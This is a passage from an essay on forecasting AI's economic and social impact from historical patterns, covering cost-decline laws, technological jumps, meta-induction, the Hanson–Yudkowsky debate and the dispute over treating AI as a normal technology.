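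The main weakness for forecasts about work is that some of the facts have much less independent support than others. "Employers prefer the cheaper of two equal substitutes" is supported by markets in coal, cloth, freight and horses, and would be credible even if nobody had studied automation. "Some valuable tasks will always need a person" gets most of its support from the record of past technologies, so using it to justify projecting that record is circular, much like the psychic's reasoning. People who expect the pattern to break have the same problem with "machines will learn every task", which they infer largely from a few years of progress on tasks that are easy to check.

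Economists could look for support outside both records. A hospital or restaurant chain could offer customers a person or a machine at the same price, then charge more for the person and see how many customers still choose the person. The result would give some idea of how much work people could keep if machines could do all of it.

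## Testing regularities on technologies they were not drawn from

Forecasters can sometimes rely on a pattern without knowing why it holds. They can check it with an out-of-sample test, in which they hide part of the record, forecast the hidden part from the rest, and measure the error. Goodman's entrenchment includes no such check, since he counted past projections whether or not they came true. Out-of-sample tests are most developed for costs, because researchers have decades of yearly prices for dozens of products.

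### Six rules for falling costs

Moore's law began as a forecast by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. In its general form, it is the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of airplanes, proposed a different rule, that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these two rules and four others on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data on each.

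Their method is hindcasting. A forecaster pretends it is, for example, 1970, fits a rule to the data up to then, and forecasts the cost in every later year. She then moves the starting date forward a year and does the same again.

| Rule | What cost depends on | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Total production to date | Best |
| Lagged Wright | Total production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
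| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | The current year's production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and current production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production | Large, erratic errors |

Nordhaus's rule fitted the data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. They attributed the bad forecasts to overfitting, which happens when a rule with too many adjustable parameters matches accidents in the data. A generalization built like grue is the extreme case of overfitting.

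The remaining five rules produced 37,745 forecast errors, which grew with the length of the forecast at nearly the same pace for each rule. A ten-year forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of nearly 3. Such forecasts are still useful for many products. A cost that falls 10 percent a year drops to about a third of its starting level in ten years and an eighth in twenty, so a forecaster who assumed no change would do much worse.

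The errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Beer and aluminum, for example, were among the easiest to forecast. The choice of rule therefore matters less for forecasting the cost of AI than which technologies AI resembles.

### Two rules the record cannot separate

If Wright's law is right, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, whereas under Moore's law the cost depends only on time. The two laws forecast almost equally well because the production of nearly every technology in the database grew roughly exponentially. Suppose that a product's total production doubles every three years and its cost falls 27 percent with each doubling. The cost then falls about 10 percent a year, and both laws fit perfectly. If total production starts to double every year, Wright's law implies that the cost will fall 27 percent a year, and Moore's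 law that it will keep falling about 10 percent.

Like "green" and "grue", the two laws agree about the examined cases but disagree about a new one, though neither seems gerrymandered. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few cases of uneven production to tell the laws apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a later comparison in which the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, with Wright's only slightly more accurate.

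Wars are a better test because governments raise production abruptly. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of the Second World War in which extra demand lowered prices, as Wright's law implies, but an exponential trend predicted prices about as well. The choice between Wright's law and an exponential trend matters for AI if companies expand production much faster than they used to.

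### How far to trust a cost forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They assumed that each technology's cost falls at its own average rate, plus or minus a random shock each year, and that later years do not undo the shocks. To make a forecast, they averaged the last m yearly changes and extended that rate from the latest cost. If we measure errors in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, the expected squared error after τ years is

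(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the second bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the rate, an error that grows with each year of the forecast. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the size of the fluctuations from few observations. With five yearly changes, the squared error is 2.4 after one year and 200 after twenty, when four-fifths of it comes from misjudging the rate. With 16 yearly changes, the twenty-year figure falls to 52. Long forecasts are therefore much less accurate for new technologies, which have only short records.

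Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. The real squared errors were about twice as large as it implied, because unusually good years tended to follow good ones and bad years to follow bad ones. When they allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well at horizons of up to twenty years. (They chose the strength of the correction to fit the errors, but a single number had to work for all twenty horizons.)

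Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in these trends and left them in the data, so the measured errors include their effect. Beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though they had less data at those horizons. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. On the line they fitted, a technology whose cost falls 10 percent a year typically strays from its trend by about 10 percent in a year, and one whose cost halves every year strays by a factor of about 1.7. If AI is like the technologies in their data, a forecaster who extends its recent pace should expect large errors, which could go in either direction.

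The weak point is how the 53 technologies were chosen. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, because they wanted to study improving technologies. The 13 included crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose about 14 percent a year in their data. They used the full series to decide which to remove, including years they then treated as unknown in the hindcasts. Investors in the first nuclear plants could not have sorted technologies this way, and for several decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

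The tests therefore support the generalization "a technology that has been getting cheaper will go on getting cheaper at about its own rate", but not "new technologies get cheaper". The first, weaker generalization may be enough for AI, which has already improved for years. However, both studies dealt with the unit costs of products, which are a different kind of measure from what AI systems can do.

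In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on how fast technologies spread. They collected 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Use of these technologies grew slowly, then quickly, then leveled off, and the S-shaped curves were very similar. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5 percent of its eventual spread were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. But all of these technologies did spread and level off, and a forecaster looking at a new product doesn't know whether it will do either. INET Oxford, the institute that published the study, is extending this work to how quickly AI tools spread and improve.

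### Sudden jumps

A trend that looks steady over decades can be a series of jumps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined the catalog records of 1.74 million electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as the speed of a memory chip, they looked for years in which the best products improved by more than about 26 percent. Of these episodes of rapid advance, 78 percent lasted a single year, and the first year supplied on average 79 percent of the improvement over three years. When they tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities, forecasts that also used information about competition and the range of products on sale were no better than forecasts based only on past advances.

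AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for much larger jumps, partly to learn whether AI might make one. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, something that improves 1 percent a year grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a century, so an invention that tripled it overnight would be a jump of more than a hundred years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the group found ten jumps of more than a hundred years in 37 trends. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, updated 2020) counts another 53 events that were smaller or less certain.

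These counts don't give a reliable probability that AI will jump, because the cases are not a fair sample. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, many of them from a Facebook question, a Quora question and personal contacts, and people naturally suggested dramatic cases. The group cautioned that it was not trying to estimate how often jumps occur in arbitrary trends.

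*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a later forum post, looked at 50 technologies and found a big discontinuity in 12. In a comment on the post, its author guessed that a more thorough investigation would confirm about a third of these as large and robust. That would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent, whereas AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32 percent of the trends it studied. The gap is probably due in part to how the cases were chosen.

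Even an accurate estimate of the share of trends that contain a large jump would differ from the chance of a jump in the next decade. If a third of all trends contain one large jump and a typical trend covers 200 years, the chance of a jump in any given decade is only about 2 percent.

The result also depends on what one measures. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary explosives, but they were so expensive that the jump in explosive power per dollar is much less clear. In an argument about whether nuclear weapons were really a sudden advance, one commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to picking the time window and the metric to fit a narrative.

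Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes large jumps harder to achieve in fast-moving fields. A quantity that grows 40 percent a year, roughly the original pace of Moore's law, would have to leap by a factor of about 400 trillion to match a century of progress. AI could hardly make a "large" jump by this standard, even if its abilities grew abruptly. The faster progress since 2024 would not count in any case, because it was a change in the rate and not a leap. The survey is good evidence against the generalization that technology never jumps, but it provides no usable probability of a jump in AI.

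### Bags of marbles

The cost studies judge forecasts for one technology partly by how forecasts for other technologies turned out. Goodman illustrated this kind of reasoning with bags of marbles. Suppose someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. If she then draws one black marble from a new bag from the stack, she has good reason to expect the rest of that bag to be black. She has learned the overhypothesis that bags in this stack are uniform in color, which supports generalizations about individual bags, such as "all the marbles in this bag are black".

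Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) gave the idea a mathematical form, a hierarchical Bayesian model. "Hierarchical" means that the model has levels. At the lower level, each bag has its own share of black marbles. At the upper level, two numbers describe the stack. One of them, β, is the average share of black. The other, α, is small if each bag is nearly all one color and large if all the bags contain a similar mixture. After k black marbles in n draws from a new bag, the chance that the next one is black is

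(αβ + k)/(α + n).

Suppose β is one half and the first marble from a new bag is black. That raises the chance that the second is black from 50 percent to 95 percent in a stack where α is 0.1, but only to 52 percent in a stack where α is 20.

Laplace's rule of succession, which gave a 3.8 percent chance of catastrophe from the next general-purpose technology, is the same formula with α fixed at 2 and β at one half. In a hierarchical model, the forecaster learns these values from the earlier bags instead of choosing them in advance. This partly answers the question of where prior probabilities come from, because the old bags can supply a prior for the new one. The forecaster can also learn the general fact faster than the particular ones, and may become sure that the bags are uniform while knowing very little about most of them.

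In the cost studies, each technology corresponds to one of Goodman's bags, and each yearly change in its cost to a marble. Both studies assume that all technologies follow the same kind of process, but with different rates and amounts of noise. This assumption let Farmer and Lafond use errors in forecasting ethylene and hard drives to judge a forecast for solar panels. They estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that solar modules would be at least as expensive in 2030 as in 2013.

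A similar argument about safety is much weaker. People have used AI for years without a catastrophe, but developers keep building more capable systems, so that record comes from systems unlike the ones whose safety we want to predict.

### Forecasting a sixth technology

A small example shows how much the family of technologies contributes to a forecast and what it takes for granted. Suppose that the costs of five technologies fell by 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 percent a year. The average is 24 percent, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the values typically lie from the average, is 18.5 points. For a sixth technology with no record of its own, the forecast is a fall of 24 percent a year, with a spread of

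18.5 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 20 points.

The 1/5 accounts for the uncertainty in an average taken from only five cases. One spread on either side gives a range of annual cost declines from 4 to 44 percent. Over ten years, a 4 percent annual decline cuts the cost by a third, while a 44 percent decline cuts it to 0.3 percent of its starting level.

The other five technologies matter less to the forecast once the sixth has its own record. Suppose the sixth's cost falls by an average of 60 percent a year for three years, and that yearly results typically vary by 15 points around the underlying rate. If the rates follow a bell curve, the best estimate is now 54 percent, with a spread of 8 points. The other five are most useful before the sixth has any record, which is also when the forecast depends most on the assumption that the sixth belongs with them.

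The calculation cannot check that assumption. Different ways of grouping the same technologies give very different forecasts for the sixth:

| Technologies grouped with the sixth | Forecast fall per year | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 24% | 20 points |
| The three slowest | 12% | 9 points |
| The two fastest | 43% | 13 points |
| All five, plus one whose cost rose 14% a year | 18% | 25 points |

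If the two fastest were kinds of computer hardware and the three slowest were chemicals, many people would group AI with the hardware. They would be relying on a theory about why hardware improves quickly, and the 13-point spread would be little better than a guess because it comes from only two cases. The last row shows that including a technology like nuclear power lowers the forecast and widens the spread.

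A model can also learn the groups. Kemp and colleagues extended theirs to sort categories into broader kinds, such as objects and substances, and learn which features tend to be uniform within each kind. But before the sixth technology has a record, the model can assign it to a group only by a feature already known, such as being software or being useful throughout the economy. Choosing that feature raises Goodman's riddle again, this time for classes of technologies.

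Break hypotheses reappear at this level. Every past technology that fits "each technology's cost falls at its own steady rate" also fits "each technology's cost falls at its own steady rate until one can do the research that improves it". Some people expect AI to reach that point and have an argument for why the rate would change. We cannot tell from the five rates in the example whether they are right.

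### Weighting methods by their past success

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz applies induction to forecasting methods instead of to events. He accepts Hume's point that nobody can show induction to be reliable without circular reasoning. As UC Irvine's *The Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2024) explains, he makes the weaker claim that a certain way of combining methods is optimal. In *Meta-Induction* (2020), Schurz describes a meta-inductive method as one that favors prediction methods according to their observed success and tries to combine their predictions in the best way.

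The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who defended ordinary induction in 1949 as the best alternative available. But the no-free-lunch theorems suggest that nobody can prove one method superior to every rival in every possible world, so Schurz compares a strategy only with the methods the forecaster can consult.

The simplest strategy is to imitate whichever method has done best so far. It can fail badly if the leading method goes wrong each time the forecaster switches to it. It is safer to average the forecasts, giving more weight to methods with smaller past errors. In one standard version, every error lies between 0 and 1, and a method whose errors so far add up to L gets the weight e^(−ηL), where η depends on the number of methods m and the number of rounds n. If the error is the distance between forecast and outcome, the average error of the combined forecast exceeds that of the best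 method by at most

√(ln m/(2n)).

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg traces Schurz's argument to such results in machine learning research on how to predict using the advice of several experts.

With 4 methods and 24 rounds, the bound is 0.17. Suppose the rounds are the 24 general-purpose technologies, all of which left people work to do, and each method gives a probability that the next technology will do the same.

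| Method | Forecast | Total error after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Always 1 | 0 |
| Break | 1, unless the technology can do all work, then 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | Always ½ | 12 |
| Alarm | Always 0 | 24 |

The coin-flip and alarm methods now have almost no weight. Continuity and break have equal weight, so if the 25th technology can do all work, the combined forecast is a 50 percent chance that people will still have work. That figure depends only on which methods the forecaster included. With three versions of the break instead of one, it would be 25 percent. Like Bayes's theorem, weighting by past success cannot distinguish between methods that have always agreed.

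Schurz's second step is to justify ordinary induction by meta-induction. He argues that the meta-inductive strategy favors ordinary induction because it has had the best record so far. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions whether the justification transfers. Sterkenburg has argued that it covers at most predictions about the near future, not general laws, and Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, develops a version meant to cover general laws as well. The difference matters here because someone could be justified in using the most successful method to predict next year's AI models without being justified in believing that every technology will leave work for people to do.

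The scheme also requires people to agree on the scores. Ancient Stoics appealed to past success to defend divination as well as science.

The guarantee's most serious limitation for AI is that it covers only the average. An average shortfall of 0.17 over 24 rounds adds up to about four rounds, so the combined forecast could be completely wrong in four cases that the best method got right and still satisfy the guarantee. An investor who forecasts the price of solar panels every year can accept this because good years make up for bad ones. But good forecasts in other rounds can't make up for a wrong forecast about a technology that ends civilization.

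Counting that error a thousand times as heavily does not help, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible error, from 0.17 to 170. Forecasters also can't simply wait for more rounds, because bringing the bound down to 0.01 with four methods would take about 6,900 rounds, and the list of general-purpose technologies has 24 entries.

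## The dispute over treating AI as a normal technology

Forecasters can't wait for thousands more general-purpose technologies before choosing a method, so they argue about which past pattern AI will continue. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether the arrival of machine intelligence would resemble earlier leaps in economic growth. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal" technology that will take decades to transform society. They had already denied that AI-caused extinction has a usable reference class.

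### Tested abstractions and deep causes

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would have almost no precedent. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10 percent. He attributed the gap to the abstractions each of them used to compare AI with the past.

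An abstraction keeps some details of a thing and ignores others. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson gives the example of a hammer. We need its length and the weight of its head to calculate how hard it hits, but its texture and color to judge how it would look on a wall. A mask with the same texture and color would help us judge how the hammer would look, but not how much weight it would add to a tool kit. A comparison is therefore good or bad only for a particular purpose. Hanson claimed that the useful abstractions for the arrival of machine minds come from economists who study innovation and growth, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar cases.

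*Test Near, Apply Far* takes its title from Hanson's rule for choosing abstractions. He argues that people invent new abstractions too easily, so they should first test them on familiar subjects, where they have plenty of data. For example, someone who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the huge voids in distant space should ask where to find or make some of it nearby. Like entrenchment, the rule favors concepts with a history, but Hanson considers how well the concepts performed, which Goodman did not count. The rule excludes the arbitrary copy of grue. It also excludes any forecast that depends on an AI improving itself, since nobody had tested a theory of self-improvement in 2008.

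Yudkowsky replied that reasoning from causes can predict things that resemble nothing in the past. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the deaths of other people who drank it. We can also predict it from what the poison does to nerves and muscles, even if nobody has ever drunk it. The second method can predict something new as long as its parts are familiar.

His best example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one other on average, and dies away if it causes fewer. Fermi calculated that the average would pass one between the 56th layer and the 57th. With 57 layers in place it reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Anyone who had extrapolated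 from the first 56 layers would have expected the reaction to die away with the 57th as well.

Fermi, however, could measure how close the pile was to the threshold. Nobody in 2008 had such a measurement for AI, and Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. He also doubted that any mathematics could give numerical predictions of the course of an AI's self-improvement. By reasoning from causes, he could describe how the pattern might break, but not how likely that was or when it would happen.

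In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky came close to restating Goodman's riddle. He took the growth of computing power under Moore's law and listed three descriptions that fit it:

- Computing power rises with time.
- It rises with investment, which has been growing even faster, so each dollar buys less progress.
- It rises with the amount of thinking that human researchers do.

Past chip progress can be described as a function of time, money or research, because all three have grown together. These descriptions make different predictions if AI researchers run on the newest chips and think faster with each generation. If progress depends on time, its rate stays the same. If it depends on research, faster chips produce faster researchers, who produce faster chips. Wright's law and Moore's law disagree in a similar way when production suddenly speeds up, and in both cases past data can't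 determine which description is right.

Yudkowsky added that a theory can pass a test that checks only some of its parts. One theory of growth holds that people make new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine three at a time, 100 ideas allow 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can explore. The theory's forecasts depend only on there being more possible ideas than people can explore. Growth data can therefore support that claim, but they provide no evidence that people combine ideas three at a time.

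Hanson answered that he asked only for abstractions that researchers had vetted, a lower standard than proof. Hundreds of economists had worked on growth theory for decades, while Yudkowsky's abstractions were his own. Yudkowsky then asked how many new assumptions would make a vetted model unvetted. Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers treated them as more labor and did not account separately for minds that think faster than people. But a hundred researchers working for a year can't always do what one researcher could do in a hundred years. Hanson agreed that a model could treat speed separately, but did not say how many assumptions were too many. Without that number, someone could apply his rule in a way that favors the models they like.

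Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions testable before it existed. Hanson conceded that some imagined observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. A reader of Overcoming Bias raised a different objection, that Newton and Einstein found it easier to test their theories far away. Astronomers checked general relativity against the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight long before engineers needed it for satellite navigation. The objection suggests that a better rule would be to test an abstraction wherever the measurements are good.

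Events since 2008 have not entirely vindicated either Yudkowsky or Hanson. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that researchers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, and said it would count somewhat against him if they did. Language models have improved roughly that way, with several companies close together. But he also doubted that AI would consist of many narrow specialists, and the leading models are general. Hanson guessed that emulations, computer copies of individual human brains, would come first, but nobody has emulated a human brain. Their main question, how fast an AI that can do AI research would improve, is still open.

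### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson preferred tested abstractions, but he still thought growth might speed up sharply. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he wrote in 1998 and later revised, divides two million years of world output into hunting, farming and industrial modes. Output grew at a steady rate within each mode, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He took this as weak evidence that a new mode might begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The world economy now doubles in about twenty years, and a hundredth of that is about ten weeks.

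In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that growth had sped up mainly in a few sudden jumps, so forecasters should expect another jump rather than smooth acceleration. He also expected the next jump to happen worldwide rather than inside one laboratory. Early humans could not pass useful brain genes to chimpanzees, but farmers and manufacturers could copy one another, and he saw no reason why AI developers could not do the same.

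This projection rests on very few past breaks. The pattern "each mode grows about a hundred times faster than the last" has two instances, farming and industry. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who puts brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word has already made most of the argument. He thought farming mattered because it led to writing and to people who could spend their lives thinking about one subject. If that is why farming mattered, the next similar event might look quite different.

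Other curves fit the long record too. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula that matched estimates of world population over about two thousand years. The formula had population growing ever faster and becoming infinite on 13 November 2026. It gives about 27 billion people for 2020, but there were fewer than 8 billion, because growth had slowed since the 1960s. Economists who look only at the past century and a half can project a third pattern, steady economic growth of a few percent a year. In 1960, a forecaster could have pointed to a good fit for any one of these patterns.

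### The case for a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They contrast their view with the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

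In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor take their abstractions from research on how inventions spread, so in Hanson's terms they are testing near and applying far. They treat invention, product development and diffusion (spread) as separate stages. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan illustrated the stages with AI for writing software. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with AI built in is a product. Individuals who use such editors to make simple apps are early adopters. In the last stage, adaptation, people reorganize what they do around the technology, for example by having software made to suit each person.

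Each stage has its own speed. A company can release a better model every few months, while a hospital may take years to change how its doctors work. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that transformative effects will arrive over decades even if the models continue to improve quickly. Prospect reports that they give safety as one reason, and that they have studied attempts to use AI for medical prediction in hospitals. Hospitals have good reason to test such programs slowly. A 2021 study of a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found that it missed two-thirds of the patients who had the condition, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

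The other main reason is that organizations have to change before they gain much. When American factories first bought electric motors, many simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work, which often meant a new building. The regularity about slow spread therefore has the kind of support Norton looks for, a known cause, and a forecaster can check whether that cause also applies to AI. It partly does, since firms will have to decide who checks an AI system's work and who answers for its mistakes. But users can open a chatbot in a browser without laying cables or putting up a new building, so they mostly avoid the physical part of the delay.

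### Replies and clarifications

*Lab vs. Life*, a response on the blog Second Thoughts, looks for the assumption that makes the essay's forecast so slow. It compares the essay with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and asks whether developers can build AGI entirely in the laboratory. If an AI can learn a job only by doing it in real firms, slow adoption will also slow the models' improvement. If laboratory training is enough, AI's capabilities can advance far ahead of its use.

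In the *AI 2027* scenario, the first important user of AI is the company that builds it. The company uses its models for AI research, which makes the next models better, while the rest of the economy has hardly changed. Progress then needs only one enthusiastic adopter, so the decades that hospitals and factories took to adopt earlier machines have no bearing on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor answer partly that firms have a commercial motive to keep AI under control, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. That is a reason to expect care in products, but a weaker reason to expect it in a company's internal research systems, where an occasional serious error may seem acceptable in exchange for speed.

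Other critics think AI could remove the causes of delay. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI systems that a firm could take on much like remote employees, without rebuilding its procedures around them. The resulting break hypothesis is that technologies spread slowly until one can do the work of fitting itself into a firm. Like "until one can do all work", this condition is clearly relevant to the outcome. The hypothesis cannot be tested against the historical record, because earlier technologies such as the dynamo could not do that work. But even a perfectly capable new accountant has to wait for access to the accounts, and ability alone does not remove delays caused by laws, contracts or distrust.

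In 2026 a blogger who writes as oliviahelens disputed the essay part by part in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. The blogger suggested that the essay was still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence about AI, and someone could equally say that dramatic forecasts attract people who like drama. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong said it repeated Scott Alexander's earlier reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The blogger agreed that the two overlapped but thought it useful to make some of the same points with another year's evidence.

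Narayanan and Kapoor later sought to clarify their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). According to daily.dev's summary, they held that barriers to deployment matter more to AI's effects than raw capability does, and that integration takes time even though anyone can get the tools at once. They also explained that they could not simply meet the *AI 2027* forecasters halfway because the two sides disagree about what causes technological change. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review each other's work, expected the label to cause misunderstanding because readers would ask how anyone could call generative AI normal. The reviewer also noted that the argument is not a case against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

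The clarifications leave a difficulty. If electricity is normal, then a normal technology can change almost everything. If the internet is also normal, it can reach billions of people within a generation. The claim that AI is normal then needs some outcome that would refute it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for telling continuity from a break:

- **Forecastability:** simple trends continue to predict performance, or they fail abruptly in many fields.
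- **Self-improvement:** people direct the improvement of AI systems, or the systems materially improve themselves without human oversight.
- **Governance:** audits and incident reports reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight.
- **Resources:** computing power, energy and data limit progress, or these limits fall away.
- **Absorption:** labor markets, schools and law adapt within years, or change overwhelms them within months.

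These are better than a label because each could count against either side, but none sets a numerical threshold. AI capabilities have accelerated since 2024, breaking the old trend, and a forecaster could call the change abrupt or point out that a new straight line soon fitted well. Sarma and colleagues suggest more exact triggers. They say governments should revise plans that assume a long timeline if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. The second trigger is close to the point on which the two sides disagree most.

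### How fast AI is spreading

Sarma and colleagues find that much of the disagreement about AGI comes from confusing what systems can do with how widely people deploy them and how far society changes as a result. The gaps between these can be long. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for the full automation of labor was 69 years later than the median forecast for machines that beat people at every task.

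The word "adoption" can mean that someone has used a technology, that people use it for a large share of their work, or that it has raised output. Writers who cite figures for the first and writers who cite figures for the last can both be right.

| Meaning of adoption | Generative AI | Earlier technology |
|---|---|---|
| Use at all | About 40% of American adults, within two years of ChatGPT's release | Personal computers: about 20%, three years after IBM's first in 1981 |
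| Share of work | 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours | Electric motors: under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, about half by 1920 |
| Effect on output | 0.125 to 0.875% | Electricity: a surge in factory productivity in the 1920s. Computers: faster productivity growth from the mid-1990s |

The 40 percent and the figures for work hours and output in Narayanan's talk come from a 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who also made the comparison with personal computers. The economic historian Paul David collected the figures for electric motors in a 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer.

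In the first row, AI spread faster than the personal computer, and ChatGPT's growth is consistent with this. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, about one person in ten worldwide. But a weekly user may ask only one question a week, and anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free, while an early computer cost thousands of dollars. The fast start may therefore reflect price more than how much people rely on AI.

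In the second row, AI looks much more like earlier technologies. The range is wide because people could report only roughly how long they used AI each day. The third row follows from the second if AI makes each assisted hour a quarter more productive. Since American labor productivity normally rises by 1.5 to 2 percent a year, the gain would equal at most about seven months of ordinary growth. These figures date from 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the figures are evidence of how AI began to spread, not of its present use.

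The best series on firms' use of AI comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent reported using AI to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 percent. The Bureau then asked a broader question, about AI in any business function, and the share was about 18 percent, rising to 22 percent by July 2026. Part of the apparent sixfold growth from 3.7 to 22 percent therefore comes from the change of question.

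Adoption speeds can be compared more fairly using the odds, which are the share of users divided by the share of non-users. For a technology that follows a standard S-shaped curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year. The odds of a firm using AI rose from 0.038 to 0.11 in a little over two years on the Census Bureau's first question, a factor of about 1.6 a year, and from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months on its second, about 1.5 a year. The odds for electric motors in factories rose from about 0.05 to 1 in two decades, or 1.16 a year. If the recent pace holds and every firm eventually takes up AI, half of American firms will use it around 2030. The rise from 3.7 percent to half would then take about seven years, compared with twenty for a similar rise in electric motors.

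This calculation favors people who expect AI to spread quickly, but it compares two different measures. The figure for motors is a share of all the power that factories used. The figure for AI counts a firm as a user even if only one employee drafts advertisements with it, and a two-person bakery counts as much as a bank. The comparable figure for AI would be the share of work it does in each firm, and estimates of work hours from 2024 suggest that this was far lower than the share of firms using AI.

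How fast AI has spread also depends on the starting date. It has spread quickly since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it has been one of the slower technologies on record if counted from the start of AI research in 1956. The choice of precedent then determines when a forecaster expects large effects on output. Factory productivity surged about forty years after the first American power stations opened in 1882, and the same delay after 2022 would put AI's surge in the 2060s. Growth sped up about fifteen years after IBM released its personal computer, which would put the surge in the late 2030s.

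If "technologies spread slowly" is about first use, it has already failed for AI. If it is about the share of work, it held in 2024. If it is about output, too little time has passed for AI to have departed from the pattern of electricity or computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast concerns the share of work and output, so ChatGPT's user numbers do not refute it. Their forecast would be harder to defend if AI came to do a tenth of all work hours within a few years, because earlier technologies took much longer to become that important.

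### Claims of inevitability

Some less cautious forecasters claim that history makes a transformation inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025) trace this idea over more than a century in *Making AI Inevitable*. They distinguish strong transformationalists, who think AI is bound to transform society, from weak transformationalists, who think it is likely to, and skeptics, who think it is neither bound nor likely to.

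Their earliest example is the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams noted that world coal output had doubled about every ten years since 1840. He generalized this into a law of acceleration for technology, and later for thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. World coal output was about 0.8 billion tons in 1900. Twelve more doublings would have brought it to over 3 trillion tons by 2020, roughly 400 times the actual figure. Adams's sixty years of data fitted his curve, but they fitted equally well any curve that matched it over those years and bent afterward.

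In 1983 the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge claimed that a technological singularity, a point beyond which machine intelligence makes human affairs unrecognizable, was more certain than how it would happen. Reasoning from causes requires knowing how something would happen before being confident that it will. Fermi could be confident that the nuclear pile would start because he knew how it worked. In 1993 Vinge named three mechanisms: accelerating technology, machines that design better machines, and competition in which nobody would want to be second.

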